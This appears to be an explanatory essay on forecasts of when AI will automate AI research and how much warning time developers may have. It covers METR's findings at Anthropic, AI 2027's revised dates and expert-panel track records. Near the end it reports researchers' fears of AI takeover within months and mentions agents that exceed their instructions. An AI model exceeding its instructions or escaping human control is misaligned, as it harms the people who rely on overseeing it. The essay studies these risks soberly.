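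The forecasters started with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They consider this a bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power and experiments. They then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

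| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
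| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods depend heavily on the same few months of data from one company. Infobae reports that METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

The February date needs particular caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. The forecasters keep only the few simulated histories in which that speed-up happened and look at what happens next. If the model left out the real cause of the acceleration, those histories reached the right speed for the wrong reason, and their later course may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the histories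 to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. They say their search for what went wrong with the model is highly preliminary.

Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he expects something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report when the companies had been saying much the same for months. One answer is that the companies had an interest in saying it, and METR had at least seen their data.

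Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do this, so the forecast for 2027 assumes that AI will be able to within about a year, not only that it will keep helping people at an increasing rate.

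### Asking a panel

Panel forecasts change much more slowly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate on a ten-point scale how important AI would be by 2040. Level 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

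The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty, and the other half from differences between people. They also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. A policymaker who plans only for the median ignores the many experts who expect much faster change.

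A panel is less likely than a single model to reach an absurd forecast because of one bad assumption, but it can miss a change that a careful modeller would catch. When the spring survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Reaching eight hours would take ten months if the horizon doubled every four months, or seventeen months if it doubled every seven. The median expert expected it to take until 2030, which would require the trend to slow sharply. Some evidence supports that view: Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks had grown far more slowly than METR's chart implied.

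### How the forecasts have turned out

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

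A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. So the result is weak evidence of how much GPT-5.2 had improved, though the forecast was still five years too late on the question the experts had answered.

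Forecasters had made similar mistakes before. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on long-term risks. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about various risks.

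In the spring 2026 survey, all three groups expected the 80% time horizon to end the year between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Another account puts it at 4 hours, which would have been longer than any of the three medians.)

Other forecasts were too early, at least for a while. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2026 or 2027, but the date has since moved to 2028. The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates both earlier and later.

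| When | What the team forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| Around the start of 2026 | Autonomous coding in about 2030 and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher: before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, on all the authors' forecasts |

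The rows cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Even so, their forecast has shifted a lot. Around the start of 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed a *Guardian* report on the later dates, in which the risk expert Malcolm Murray said people were beginning to realise the "enormous inertia" of the real world. Ten months later, the team's forecast had returned to 2027.

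The team had also graded *AI 2027* against events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, this figure came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centres. The team estimated that AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, and one of the scenario's defenders replied that it had since passed the prediction. The team's estimate of the research speed-up has now risen so much that it considers reality five months ahead of the scenario.

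The sceptics of a speed-up also have a mixed record. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's figure, it would reach a month in early 2028, so that forecast could still be right by a few weeks.

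Predictions by AI companies are harder to score. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to supply a testable version of it. The paper describes the prediction as unlikely to come true, and says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted intermediate steps, so that outsiders could check its forecast early.

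Panels of forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI systems' test scores, while *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would help researchers in practice by early 2026. This matters for safety because a break-in either works or doesn't, like a solution to a programming problem, whereas writing a good research paper depends on judgement that tests measure badly. The forecasters' record on tests may therefore be a better guide to their mistakes about hacking than their record on jobs or research.

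### How much warning

An arrival date alone is little help in judging whether trial and error will work, because developers also need time between the first clear signs of dangerous autonomy and its arrival. If it came in 2045 and those signs appeared only six months earlier, developers would have less time to practise on real examples than if it came in 2029 after clear signs in 2026. They could do general research before the signs appeared, but they couldn't study failures they hadn't yet seen. LeCun's expectation of gradual progress is reassuring mainly because it implies a long interval between the first signs and dangerous autonomy.

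Few people have forecast this interval. The closest work is on takeoff speed, which usually means the time between AI about as capable as people and AI far more capable. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was about three years.

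More recent estimates give shorter timelines. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In November, Lifland and colleagues used a newer, simpler model by Davidson, which put superintelligence about a year away. That estimate assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through better software, without more chips. If it can't, the pace depends on how fast companies can build data centres.

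METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, if AI reached various hypothetical levels of skill at AI research. This is a sensible approach because it connects signs people could recognise with what would follow. But the survey was a pilot with too few people to represent the field's views, and they answered more than a year before METR's findings at Anthropic.

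The institute's larger surveys allow a rough and much more comfortable estimate. If a major AI disaster happens, the median expert expects it by about 2035, and if AGI arrives this century, by about 2050. Taken at face value, this leaves fifteen years to learn from the disaster. The same experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so they may expect governments to act before the disaster as well. (In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, but it did so after their release, so this didn't count.)

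The difference between the two medians isn't a forecast of warning time, though. The experts answered the questions in separate surveys, with different conditions attached to each question, and some of them may expect AGI first and the disaster afterwards. The disasters they most commonly expected were cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and engineers might learn nothing from an infrastructure failure about agents that exceed their instructions.

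If each round of correction takes two months, there would be time for four rounds in nine months, 18 in three years, and 90 in fifteen years. The shortest estimates come from people who extend recent trends inside AI companies, and the longest come from panels that have tended to underestimate AI's test scores. The panels' record makes it unwise to rely on having fifteen years, but it doesn't make nine months likely.

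Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. The median expert gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity if progress is slow, and a 5% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The panel also disagreed about what warnings would achieve. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

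Two well-known researchers now think very little time is left. Lifland is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2022 that people would learn a great deal from earlier failures, said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "loss of control" to mean human extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. These are different outcomes, so a forecast that leaves the term undefined would be hard to score.

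People also disagree about whether the warning signs have already appeared. Ajeya Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own view of where it stood. Anthropic withheld so much of METR's evidence that outsiders can't check whether the threshold has been crossed, and waiting uses up any time they have left to respond.
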